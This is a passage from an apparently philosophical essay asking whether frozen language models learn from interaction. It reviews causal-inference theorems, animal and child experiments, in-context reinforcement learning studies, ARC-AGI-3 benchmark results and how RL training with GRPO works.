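Part of this argument is sound. Suppose an hourly log records whether a lamp in a workshop is on and whether a machine is humming. Both are on in 40% of the entries and both are off in another 40%. Only the lamp is on in 10%, and only the machine is on in the remaining 10%. The machine therefore hums in 80% of the hours when the lamp is on.

At least three arrangements would produce this log. The lamp's circuit may start the machine, or the machine may light the lamp. Or both may depend on a hidden master switch that is on half the time, with each matching the switch about 89% of the time. A longer log wouldn't show which arrangement is real, because all three would produce the same percentages. They differ only in what would happen if someone set the lamp or the machine by hand.

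| Arrangement | Chance of humming if someone turns on the lamp | Chance the lamp is lit if someone starts the machine |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp starts the machine | 80% | 50% |
| The machine lights the lamp | 50% | 80% |
| A hidden switch controls both | 50% | 50% |

The causal hierarchy theorem makes this point general. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) summarises it as showing that even complete knowledge of what one would observe is almost always too little to answer every question about interventions. With extra assumptions about how the variables affect each other, one can sometimes tell which is the cause, but those assumptions don't come from the observations.

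Now suppose that on some days an electrician tossed a coin every hour to set the lamp, and that the log marks those days. A reader can check whether the machine hums 80% or 50% of the time when the lamp is on during the marked hours. The reader can then tell whether the lamp starts the machine, even though they never touched either one. This works because the coin cut the link between the lamp and its usual causes, no matter who tossed it. But the reader needs to know which entries came from the coin. If the electrician instead set the lamp based on something the log leaves out, the record could be misleading, and a model that copied him could fall into self-delusion.

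Human writing contains many records like the marked hours, such as lab reports, accounts of failed recipes and exchanges between programmers about a bug. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that reading a scientific paper instead of writing it doesn't make its data observational. They were answering the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who had argued that a system which only fits observed data can't get beyond associations. Pearl's limit applies to data without interventions. A base model's training is passive, but much of its data describes what people did and what followed.

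### Kittens on a carousel

The best-known experiment comparing active and passive movement seems to support the argument from knowledge. In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and brought them out in pairs, for a few hours a day, into a lit enclosure. One kitten could walk around, and its movements turned a bar that carried the other along a matching path in a gondola. Both saw much the same changing scene, but only the first produced the changes by walking.

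The active kittens later stretched out their paws when lowered towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects and avoided an apparent drop. The carried kittens generally failed these tests, but they caught up within days once they could walk around in the light.

These tests measure how well an animal coordinates sight with its own movement. A carried kitten saw the scene shift, but its leg movements hadn't caused the shift, so it couldn't learn how a step changes the view. Held and Hein matched what the two kittens saw, but the carried kitten had no access to the signals that moved the active kitten's legs, so it received less than a full record of what the active kitten did and what followed. Gato's logs contain both the commands sent to the robot arm and the images that came back, so a network trained on them gets the record of actions that the carried kitten lacked.

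The experiment also did not test agency. Between sessions, the carried kittens moved about in the dark with their mothers and littermates, so it would be odd to say that they began to act only when they learned to judge a drop.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a network could learn to experiment without ever running an experiment. In each round of their game, five variables, A to E, influenced each other through a new set of links. The player had five moves to force variables up or down and see how the others responded. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose a move. An expert program forced each variable in turn, worked out the links and made the best move. The network learned only to predict the expert's recorded moves, much as the chess copier does.

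In every record, D had no influence on E, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated because something else affected both. The network then chose its own moves in rounds where E depended mainly on D. This was a hard test because the network had separate inputs and moves for each variable, so nothing in its design implied that D could do what A had done. It still earned close to the best possible reward. A simpler strategy could have earned some of that reward, so the researchers compared the network's final moves with those of four simpler strategies. One repeated whichever move had produced the highest value of the goal variable, and another chose the variable most correlated with it. The optimal strategy matched the network's moves better than any of the four.

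In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in that round. The network learned to test only those five, once each, even when the records contained no experiments on that combination of variables.

Copying the expert doesn't lead to self-delusion here, because the record contains everything the expert knows about the links. But a follow-up experiment showed that the network still had to intervene in the new system during the test, rather than only watch it. The network had learned from the records how to investigate a system, and it then used its own moves to find the facts about this one. The argument from knowledge is therefore right that someone has to intervene in a new system to discover its causes, but wrong that a player can learn to do this only by practising. The dispute about in-context learning is partly about whether a frozen network has learned something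 when it discovers a new link.

Explanations in the training records helped networks learn a harder game. Objects on a screen differed in colour, shape and texture, and in each round the player earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in one of these respects. The player could use a wand to make an object the only square one, for example, then pick it up and see whether a reward followed. The records included comments on the results, such as that the object was correct because of its unique shape. Networks trained to predict both the moves and the comments learned the game more readily and handled new cases better than networks trained to predict only the moves.

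The comments could even determine which rule a network learned when the moves fitted several. In another set of records, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so three rules fitted equally well, as in the workshop log. Networks that had learned to predict comments about shape later chose the object with the odd shape, and those trained on comments about texture chose the one with the odd texture. Text often explains why something worked, so it helps language models in a way that a bare list of chess moves doesn't.

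Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind base model with 70 billion weights. They gave it a prompt describing four sample games in which only two of the three features mattered. Chinchilla could then handle a game in which the third feature mattered, but only if the samples included explanations or written reasoning. This is weaker evidence than the network experiments provide, because the researchers had picked samples that worked well for the two familiar features, and Chinchilla had already been trained on a great deal of text about colours and shapes.

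The systems in these games were all small, with simple links and few possible moves. Lampinen and colleagues expect models with some active training to develop more robust strategies than models trained only passively. Their result shows what a model can learn from records of an expert's well-chosen experiments, but not how much of this it could learn from ordinary text.

### Transmission and innovation

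The psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, argue that it is a mistake to think of language models as individual agents. They compare the models to writing, print and libraries, which pass on what people already know. Children also imitate, sometimes copying even steps that do nothing, but they discover new things by acting on the world and revising their ideas when the results surprise them. In the psychologists' view, no part of a language model's training is aimed at finding out what is true.

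One experiment tested whether people and models could find a new use for a familiar object. In one problem, participants had to draw a circle without a compass and could choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is the object usually used with a compass, but the teapot has a round base they could trace. In a control task, participants only said which object goes best with a compass. The researchers gave the models the same problems as text, with the options in all six possible orders.

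| | Chooses the usual companion, when asked what goes together | Chooses the object that would work |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

All five models did worse than the children at finding the new use, but their scores varied widely. Text-davinci-003 scored 9%, well below the 33% expected from random choice, so it consistently chose the wrong object. GPT-4 came within ten points of the children. This spread makes it hard to attribute the failures to a fixed limit of learning from text. Yiu and colleagues note that GPT-4 also learned from images and from human feedback, either of which may explain its lead. The test also measures interaction only indirectly, because the children chose from the same three options as the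 models and didn't try any of them out.

The other experiment used a blicket detector, a machine that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Some machines turn on with any single blicket, and others require a combination. Because the machine and the word are new to children, they can't rely on what adults have told them. Four-year-olds tried objects freely and worked out which ones were blickets. The researchers gave descriptions of the children's tests and results to several language models, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA. The models failed to infer the general rule.

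Yiu and colleagues report that two standard RL programs, which learn by acting, also struggled, even though they had trained on every kind of rule beforehand. Lack of practice alone therefore can't explain why the language models failed.

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which agents built on language models chose their own tests. The agents reliably found rules that any one of several objects could satisfy, but failed to find rules that required a combination of objects. Adults have the same bias, whereas young children explore with fewer preconceptions.

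The newest of these experiments finds a much smaller gap. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), again including Gopnik, renamed the blickets "nexioms" and gave four objects to adults and to six language models. Both groups could run as many tests as they liked. The models' machines always had two nexioms. If either nexiom was enough to light the machine, two of the four objects lit it on their own. If both were needed, no single object lit it, and only one of the six possible pairs did. The figures below count a participant as successful only if they found both the rule and the exact set of nexioms.

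| | Any nexiom is enough | All nexioms needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 (94%) | 34 of 51 (67%) |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 (100%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 (79%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 (46%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |

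GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both kinds of machine. Samiei and colleagues conclude that models still lag behind the best human explorers on the harder rule, but they selected those people for their perfect scores. Most of the other models failed on the harder rule, and newer models have since superseded all six.

GPT-5's success doesn't show that recorded text was enough, because OpenAI also trained it by RL. The test may not have been new to it either. In 2023, some models were already citing published articles on blicket detectors as the source of their answers. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of puzzle generators for training models by RL, includes one that can produce unlimited blicket problems. Replacing "blicket" with "nexiom" does little to make the test new for a model that has practised on the same kind of puzzle. GPT-5's success does, however, refute the claim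 that language models inherently can't solve the problem.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) raises a harder test of innovation. It points out that for a culture to progress, people have to recognise how a new solution improves on the old one and explain the improvement so that others can build on it. This is close to what Byrnes doubted that models in a sealed box could do, and a puzzle with four objects doesn't test it.

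### Why people learn more by doing

Samiei and colleagues also used the paired design of the kitten experiment with human adults. Each of 102 people watched the tests and results of one person who had explored freely. When all the nexioms were needed, 69% of the explorers identified the right objects, compared with 45% of the watchers.

Unlike the carried kitten, the watchers had the full record of actions and results, so missing information can't explain the difference. An explorer can pick a test to settle a question she already has in mind, while a watcher has to work out why someone else picked it and may pay less attention. People evidently make better use of evidence they chose themselves, but this may not be true of a system with a different kind of attention and memory. Samiei and colleagues report that language models did not consistently gain from choosing their own tests.

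A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests. Only 12% of them identified the right objects on the harder machines, far fewer than in the group that just watched. Samiei and colleagues infer that planning a test helps people only if they see the result of that test. That seems right, though seeing the result of a different test may also actively confuse them.

### What a capable system must have learned

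Another approach is to start with a system that copes well with change and ask what it must already know. Richens and Everitt consider a system that sees some facts, makes a decision and receives a score. Someone then intervenes on the environment and tells the system what has changed, and the system must immediately make good decisions without retraining. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. To judge the patients' risks without trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

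Richens and Everitt prove that if a system decides optimally after every such intervention, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the network of causes behind its score. This holds for almost all tasks in which the best decision depends on the environment. If the decisions fall slightly short of optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to choose well after any of these interventions.

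The workshop shows how the reconstruction works. Suppose a system may bet on whether the machine will hum, and the bet is worth taking only if the chance is above 60%. An experimenter forces the lamp on with probability q and off otherwise, and tells the system what q is. If the lamp starts the machine, the chance of humming is

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

so a perfect bettor starts to accept when q passes 2/3. Under either of the other arrangements the chance stays at 50%, and a perfect bettor always declines. An outsider who sees where the decisions change can therefore tell whether the lamp starts the machine. Bellot and colleagues' medical AI was unpredictable because the observer had seen it only in familiar conditions. Here the observer sees it in every changed condition.

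A later theorem replaces changed conditions with a variety of goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a system that can pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals, for any combination of them. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From its choices alone, one can then estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given result, with an error of at most

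√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the system is perfect at sequences of 51 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.1. If it succeeds only half as often as it could, the limit rises to about 0.14. So a system that often fails at very long tasks must still have learned a fairly accurate model.

The method is to offer the system a choice between two incompatible goals and see which one it attempts. Suppose a button opens a gate 70% of the time, and the system will press it ten times. Before pressing, it must choose whether to aim for the gate to open more than k times or at most k times. A perfect system chooses "more than k" up to k = 6 and "at most k" from k = 7. The switch shows that it has, in effect, the right figure of about 70%.

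A system that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities. This fits with Butlin's emphasis on consequences over a whole episode.

The theorem shows that a system "contains" a model of its environment only in the sense that one can calculate the model from the system's policy. Richens and colleagues say that it doesn't show how, or whether, the system uses such a model. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and history would also contain a model in this sense. The proof also assumes that the system sees the whole state of its environment, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that this assumption isn't essential.

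Showing that a network uses its model requires examining its internal activity. Richens and Everitt describe a study of a small GPT network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. When they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for boards outside the training data. The network was trained only on game records, and it passed the test that Arghal and colleagues' maze experiment still needed.

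Both theorems concern what a system has learned, regardless of how it learned it, so they can't directly support the interaction criterion. The 2024 theorem doesn't involve interaction at all, since it covers only decisions that don't affect the facts being judged. A system that diagnosed patients perfectly but never learned what happened to them could meet its conditions.

The theorems imply, as Richens and Everitt point out, that rewarding a system for coping with change won't help if its training data leave the causes undetermined. A network trained only on the unmarked hours of the workshop log can't reliably bet well when someone forces the lamp on. It needs data from the electrician's coin tosses, or a correct assumption from another source, but it doesn't have to toss the coins itself.

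Richens and colleagues, for example, trained a system on records from an artificial environment with 20 states and five possible actions, in which a random process had chosen every action. With longer records, the system could handle longer sequences of goals, and the model they extracted from its choices became more accurate. The system still failed completely at some goals, so it didn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, but the average error stayed small. The random actions themselves carried essentially no information, and the system's own choices played no part in collecting the data.

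Records of that quality exist for few real environments. Richens and colleagues conclude that where nobody can learn a good model in advance, a system will have to do some of its learning while interacting with its environment, no faster than the environment responds. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen may have to open the cupboards to find out what is in them, whatever its makers trained it on.

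## Does learning within a context window count?

Suppose the robot in the unfamiliar kitchen runs on a frozen model. It opens the left-hand cupboard, finds plates, and an hour later goes straight to that cupboard for a plate. Its weights haven't changed, but its input now includes a record of what it did and found, which changes what it does next. If its makers trained it only on recorded data, it is an agent under the interaction criterion only if this change counts as learning. The same applies to frozen language models with tools.

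### From guessing to choosing

Suppose a game has two buttons. One pays a coin 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the player doesn't know which is which. Engineers train a network on many such games until it interprets the results as well as possible, then freeze its weights.

Every press gives the network a clue. If the left button pays, or the right button doesn't, the odds that the left one is better go up by a factor of four. Let d be the number of clues in favour of the left button minus the number in favour of the right. Then

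P(left is better) = 4ᵈ / (4ᵈ + 1)

| What the input contains | Probability that left is better | Next press |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | Either |
| Left didn't pay | 20% | Right |
| Left didn't pay, right paid | 6% | Right |
| Left didn't pay, right paid, right didn't pay | 20% | Right |

Over many games, the network picks the better button half the time in the first round, 80% of the time in the second and 98% of the time in the tenth. If someone clears the input, the network goes back to guessing.

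Strictly speaking, the network's policy never changes, because a policy already specifies how to act after every possible history. But the network does act differently from that point on, because it uses a rule in its weights to interpret the clues in its input about this particular pair of buttons.

### Slow training, fast learning

A network can get such a rule through meta-learning, in which slow training on many tasks produces a system that learns a new task quickly. In one method, RL², the network makes several attempts at each task and carries information from each attempt to the next. An RL algorithm adjusts the network's weights based on the total reward from all the attempts, so an attempt that earns no reward can still be worthwhile if it provides information that helps in the next one. This training may take a billion steps, but the trained network can learn a new task within a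 single run.

The RL² network acts throughout its training. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, got a similar ability from prediction alone. They ran ordinary RL programs on many separate tasks and saved each program's history, from its first clumsy attempts to competent play. They then trained a transformer to predict the recorded actions, with the same kind of penalty as for the kettle sentence:

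−Σ log p(aₜ | earlier observations, actions and rewards, and the current observation)

The recorded programs improved with practice, so a network given several of their attempts can predict the next one well only if it predicts slightly better play. When the network itself plays, it is given its own attempts instead, so continuing the pattern means improving on what it has just done.

One test took place in a dark room of 9 by 9 squares with an invisible goal. The network started in the middle, knew its own position and had 20 steps per attempt. The only sign of the goal was a reward whenever the network reached it. The training records did not show where the goal was in a new room, but the network found it and went back there in later attempts. In another game, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, with 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible combinations of positions. The records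 covered fewer than 2,000 of these, yet the network played nearly as well as possible on combinations that were mostly new to it.

Laskin and colleagues trained a second network in the same way, but only on records of experts that had finished learning. It failed to learn in most of the games. When they started both networks with the record of a half-competent player, the expert-trained network improved a little and then roughly levelled off, while the other kept improving until it was nearly optimal. Improvement also required a context window covering about one attempt, and near-optimal learning required two to four. Laskin and colleagues think earlier systems such as Gato could not improve by trial and error because their records showed no learning, or because their windows were too short to capture it.

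Self-delusion may also be part of the explanation. The experts already knew where the goal was, so a network trained on their records may treat its own first steps as evidence of where the goal is. The beginners knew only what they had learned from their own history, most of which fits in a long window.

Byrnes doubted that a model can imitate the change from novice to expert in a way that carries over to a new subject. Algorithm Distillation is a modest counterexample, since it carried over to new tasks of a familiar kind. In one test with ten slot-machine arms, the rewards were under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time during training and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time during the test. The Algorithm Distillation network did almost as well as the program it had copied, while the RL² network failed to adapt.

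### Do language models explore?

Language models learn mostly from text, not from the complete histories of programs that learn. They can learn from their own trials only if they try enough options, and a natural way of playing can keep them from doing so.

Suppose one button pays 60% of the time and the other 40%. A greedy player tries each once, then always presses the one with the higher average so far. In 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of games, the better button fails on its first try and the worse one pays. The better button's average is then zero and the worse one's always stays above zero, so the player never presses the better button again and never discovers the mistake.

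The program that Laskin and colleagues' network copied in the slot-machine game avoids this by favouring options it has rarely tried. A common version gives each option the score

average payment + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the player has tried that option. Suppose that after ten rounds the better button has failed once, and the worse one has paid four times in nine tries. Their scores are about 2.1 and 1.2, so the player goes back to the better button.

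Krishnamurthy and colleagues, in *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), gave language models slot-machine problems entirely in the prompt, which described the game and gave the results so far. The only combination of model and prompt that explored satisfactorily was GPT-4 reasoning in writing, with a summary of the results that another program had prepared. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the finding is mainly of historical interest, but it shows that a model may fail to use a record it can read.

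Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used slot-machine games and tic-tac-toe to look for the causes. They found that models were greedy, tended to repeat whichever action was most common in the input, and often failed to act on what they knew. The repetition resembles self-delusion, in that an action becomes more likely just because the model has already taken it. Further training by RL on the models' own written reasoning made them explore more and act on their knowledge more often. A model's ability to learn within a run can therefore depend on what it learned from earlier trials.

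Two other studies found more learning, in tasks with less need to explore. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had models sort texts into categories. After each answer, the models received a reward instead of the correct label. Models with 500 million to 70 billion weights learned from these rewards, even when the category names were abstract labels that gave no hint of their meaning. A model couldn't have known beforehand what an arbitrary label stood for, so it must have learned this from the rewards. But Monea and colleagues found that the learning was unstable at first and that the models were poor at reasoning about their errors.

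Song and colleagues, in *Reward Is Enough* (2025), gave a model a numerical score after each answer, then asked it to try again with all its earlier answers and scores in the prompt. Its answers improved as the record grew, on tasks that included arithmetic puzzles and creative writing. They improved even when the model scored its own answers. It then received no new information from outside, so it was making better use of what it already knew, not learning about an environment. Improvement within a run is therefore not enough to meet the interaction criterion.

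More recent models explore better. GPT-5, for example, found the hidden rules of the nexiom machines. But *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) still separates problems that a model can handle using only the prompt from those that need an explicit algorithm for choosing among options. If a separate program decides what to try next, the whole system is doing the exploring, rather than the model.

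### Unfamiliar games without instructions

The most direct public test of this kind of learning is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. At each step, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games without any instructions.

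The scoring rewards systems that need little experience. If a person completes a level in h actions and an AI system takes a actions, the system's score for that level is

(h / a)², or 1 if the system takes fewer actions than the person

At launch, h was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. A system that needs twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. An inefficient system can therefore score very low even if it sometimes succeeds. Thinking between moves does not affect the score.

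Scores rose quickly from a best of 0.50% at launch, a figure reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). The July figures below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the September ones from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also by ARC Prize. The later standard scores come from a news report, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). ARC Prize doesn't name the set-up behind Fable 5.2's 97.72%, but the lower standard score implies it belongs in the last column.

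| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With the provider's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model in September, had the same weights in both set-ups. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. In OpenAI's, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses older material when the record gets long. Keeping this material helped more than reasoning harder at each step. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's set-up with its reasoning effort set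 to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard one.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes settings that kept the model's reasoning and condensed its old context. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the resulting score was 38.3%, and the official set-up had discarded the model's reasoning after every action.

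The gap suggests that much of what a model works out about a game is in the record of the run, and that the model's notes preserve only part of this. The gap doesn't show how much of the model's success comes from learning, because the model acts and sees the results in both set-ups. A more direct test would erase the record at the start of each level and count how many extra actions the model needs.

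Astra's notes give some idea of what it learns. ARC Prize found that it recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact shorthand it had made up for the game. In a separate set-up where it could also write and run code, it began a maze-like game with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what it saw. A model that compares its predictions with the results and corrects its account of the game seems to be surprised in the sense that matters, although its weights stay the same. Sutton denied that a language model can be surprised in this sense.

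Software can also organise the learning process for a model. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes a scaffold that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against the game's history, and use it to plan. The team reports a score of about 99% on the published games without changing the model's weights. ARC Prize has not verified this figure, and the team reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result.

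These games have fixed rules and no randomness, so one trial can be enough to learn what an action does. A near-perfect score therefore doesn't show that a model explores well when results are noisy, as they are with slot machines. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

### Why the place of storage may not matter

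The case for counting in-context learning as learning in the full sense starts from a similarity between a frozen network in a loop and an ordinary RL program: both have a fixed part and a changing part. An RL program has fixed code that reads a set of numbers, chooses an action, receives the result and writes new numbers. In Räz's model for the invasion game, for example, the update rule stays the same while the connection weights change. In a frozen network, the weights stay the same while the history grows.

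Suppose someone stored the connection weights of Räz's model in a separate file and gave them to the program as input in every round. The model would play exactly as before. It would be odd to say it had stopped learning because engineers now called the changing numbers "input". So if defenders of the interaction criterion accept Räz's model, they need another reason to reject a frozen network that improves in the same way.

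One possible reason is that a record of results is only data, whereas learning changes how a system is disposed to act. A student with an open textbook hasn't learned the material just because she can look it up. But the network with two buttons acts differently after each result, so its dispositions change as the record grows. The textbook comparison better fits a model that stores results without using them, as most of the models Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested seem to have done.

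If learning in context counts, the frozen network is an agent throughout the run on the can-learn reading, because it has the ability to learn even before its first move. On the is-learning reading, it is an agent while the results keep changing what it does. On the has-learned reading, a network with no earlier learning of its own becomes an agent once its trials during the run have shaped its behaviour.

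### Recognising a game or learning it

The main objection to calling this learning is that the model may only be recognising something it already knows. The network with two buttons has two ready-made ways to play, and it uses the results only to choose between them. It can learn at most one bit of information about the game, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. The position of the goal in the dark room carries log₂ 81, or about 6.3, bits, and the positions of the key and the door together carry about 12.7. In each case, the model already has the list of possible answers from training.

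ARC-AGI-3 has produced evidence of recognition, some of it mistaken. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. The models repeatedly mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves on the wrong rules. They often noticed what a single action did but failed to combine such observations to understand the whole game. For example, Opus 4.7 worked out that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but never realised that it had to line up the container first to reproduce the target picture.

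Later models may be better at recognizing familiar games as well as at learning new ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on games of the same type, although he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used.

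This makes the ARC-AGI-3 scores harder to interpret. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It may have learned more from the result of each action than people do, or it may have known more about such games from the start. A system that already knew every rule would get a perfect score without learning anything about how the games work. Fast learning and good prior knowledge could therefore produce the same scores, though Astra's growing set of programs for the maze game suggests that it didn't know all the rules when it began.

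Even pure recognition can involve learning from interaction. A doctor who learned about two diseases in medical school can still learn which one a patient has by trying a treatment. Similarly, the network in the dark room learns where the goal is by moving around. Learning a fact of this kind seems to be enough to meet the interaction criterion.

Selecting among existing strategies is not enough for Räz's argument, which requires the system to acquire the mechanism behind its behaviour. A network that only makes such a selection acquires little of that mechanism during the run. Someone who rejects in-context learning because it is retrieval therefore needs a stricter version of the has-learned reading, on which the system must have learned how to act and not just which situation it is in. That version is harder to apply than it looks, because a long record can lead a model to combine known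 steps into a plan it has never used before, and people make most of their new plans this way too.

### What is left when the run ends

When a run ends and nobody saves the record, the model loses everything it learned during that run. It starts the next run with the same weights and has to find the plates again. In-context learning is therefore quite unlike animal learning, which usually has lasting effects.

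But forgetting something later doesn't mean that one never learned it. A hotel guest who discovers that the shower takes five minutes to get hot, and allows for this all week, has learned it even if she forgets it by the following month. What happens after the run doesn't matter on the is-learning reading, because that criterion concerns only what the system is doing now. It doesn't matter on the can-learn reading either, because the model is just as able to learn in the next run.

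The loss matters more on the has-learned reading. If the model has no other history of its own, it would stop being an agent at the end of each run and have to become one again in the next. That sounds strange if the candidate for agency is the set of weights, but less so if it is the single run. Two copies of the same network can explore two different kitchens at once, and each learns things that the other doesn't. Each run then has its own short history, while the weights have no experience of either kitchen. Excluding such short-lived agents would mean requiring learning to last, which none of the three readings does. Memory that outlasts a run would meet that requirement.

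### Whose learning is it?

Another objection is that a network's ability to adjust within a context window should be credited to training. Kenton and colleagues counted the process that trains an RL network as an agent, but generally not the frozen network, which wouldn't adapt if its controls were reversed. If training also produced the ability to adjust, one could see the adjustment as just another fixed response learned in training.

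This objection holds for a network that can't adjust, but not for one with a suitable ability to learn in context. Such a network would press the old button, see the wrong result and switch. It would change what it does because its actions now have different effects, which is what Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. The slot-machine test with the odd and even arms is close to this case. Training had mostly rewarded the odd-numbered arms, so a network that only repeated what used to work would have stayed with them.

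Training gives a network the ability to learn in context, but not the information it learns there. Evolution similarly gave animals the ability to learn, and we still credit the animal, not evolution, with learning where the water is. Räz himself accepted that his model's learning rule came from its designers. A critic who credits in-context learning entirely to training would have to require that a system also acquire its learning rule through its own interaction. That requirement applies the has-learned reading to the learning rule itself, and it would exclude Räz's model and probably every newborn animal.

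Where the learning rule came from may still matter to Butlin, whose condition is that the process behind a system's behaviour took account of consequences. The RL² network easily meets this condition, because its own rewards shaped its weights. The network trained by Algorithm Distillation got its rule by copying, much like the chess copier, whose moves Butlin attributes to the original player's purposes. But unlike the chess copier, which does nothing with the results of its moves, this network uses its rewards to get more reward in later attempts, so the process that guides it during a run includes learning from consequences. If Butlin's condition can apply to that process as well as to training, the network meets it after a few attempts, even though it was trained only to predict.

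## Intermediate cases: reinforcement learning, memory and scaffolds

Most commercial language models fall somewhere between a pure predictor and an animal that learns all its life. After pretraining, developers train them with reinforcement learning, usually freeze the weights, and run them in scaffolds that may save notes from one day to the next. Reinforcement learning and saved notes each add some learning from the system's own interaction, but neither fully matches the animal's lifelong learning.

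### What RL does to a pretrained model

A common form of RL uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code with tests. The model writes several attempts at a problem, say eight, and the checker gives each one a 1 or a 0. The training program compares each score with the average for the group. It then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable. In GRPO, a widely used method, the size of the push is

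advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right attempts get an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. The adjusted model then writes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The score is what separates this from training a model on its own unfiltered text, where the pushes cancel out on average. If r(x) is the score of text x, then

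Σ p(x) r(x) ∇ log p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) r(x)

The right-hand side is the direction in which the average score rises. Because the score belongs to the whole attempt, an early step becomes more probable if the solutions that contain it tend to score well. Training therefore favours outputs for what they led to, as Butlin requires. In a maths problem, though, an early step leads mostly to more of the model's own text, and the checker only marks the solution right or wrong at the end. A model that trains with tools also receives responses from files, programs or search engines.

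With this method, a model learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt. If all eight attempts score 0, each score equals the average, so the scores don't make any of the attempts more or less likely in future. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a less than 1% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts.

### New abilities or better selection

Since RL strengthens attempts that the model already makes, it might only select among abilities that pretraining supplied. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models many tries at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

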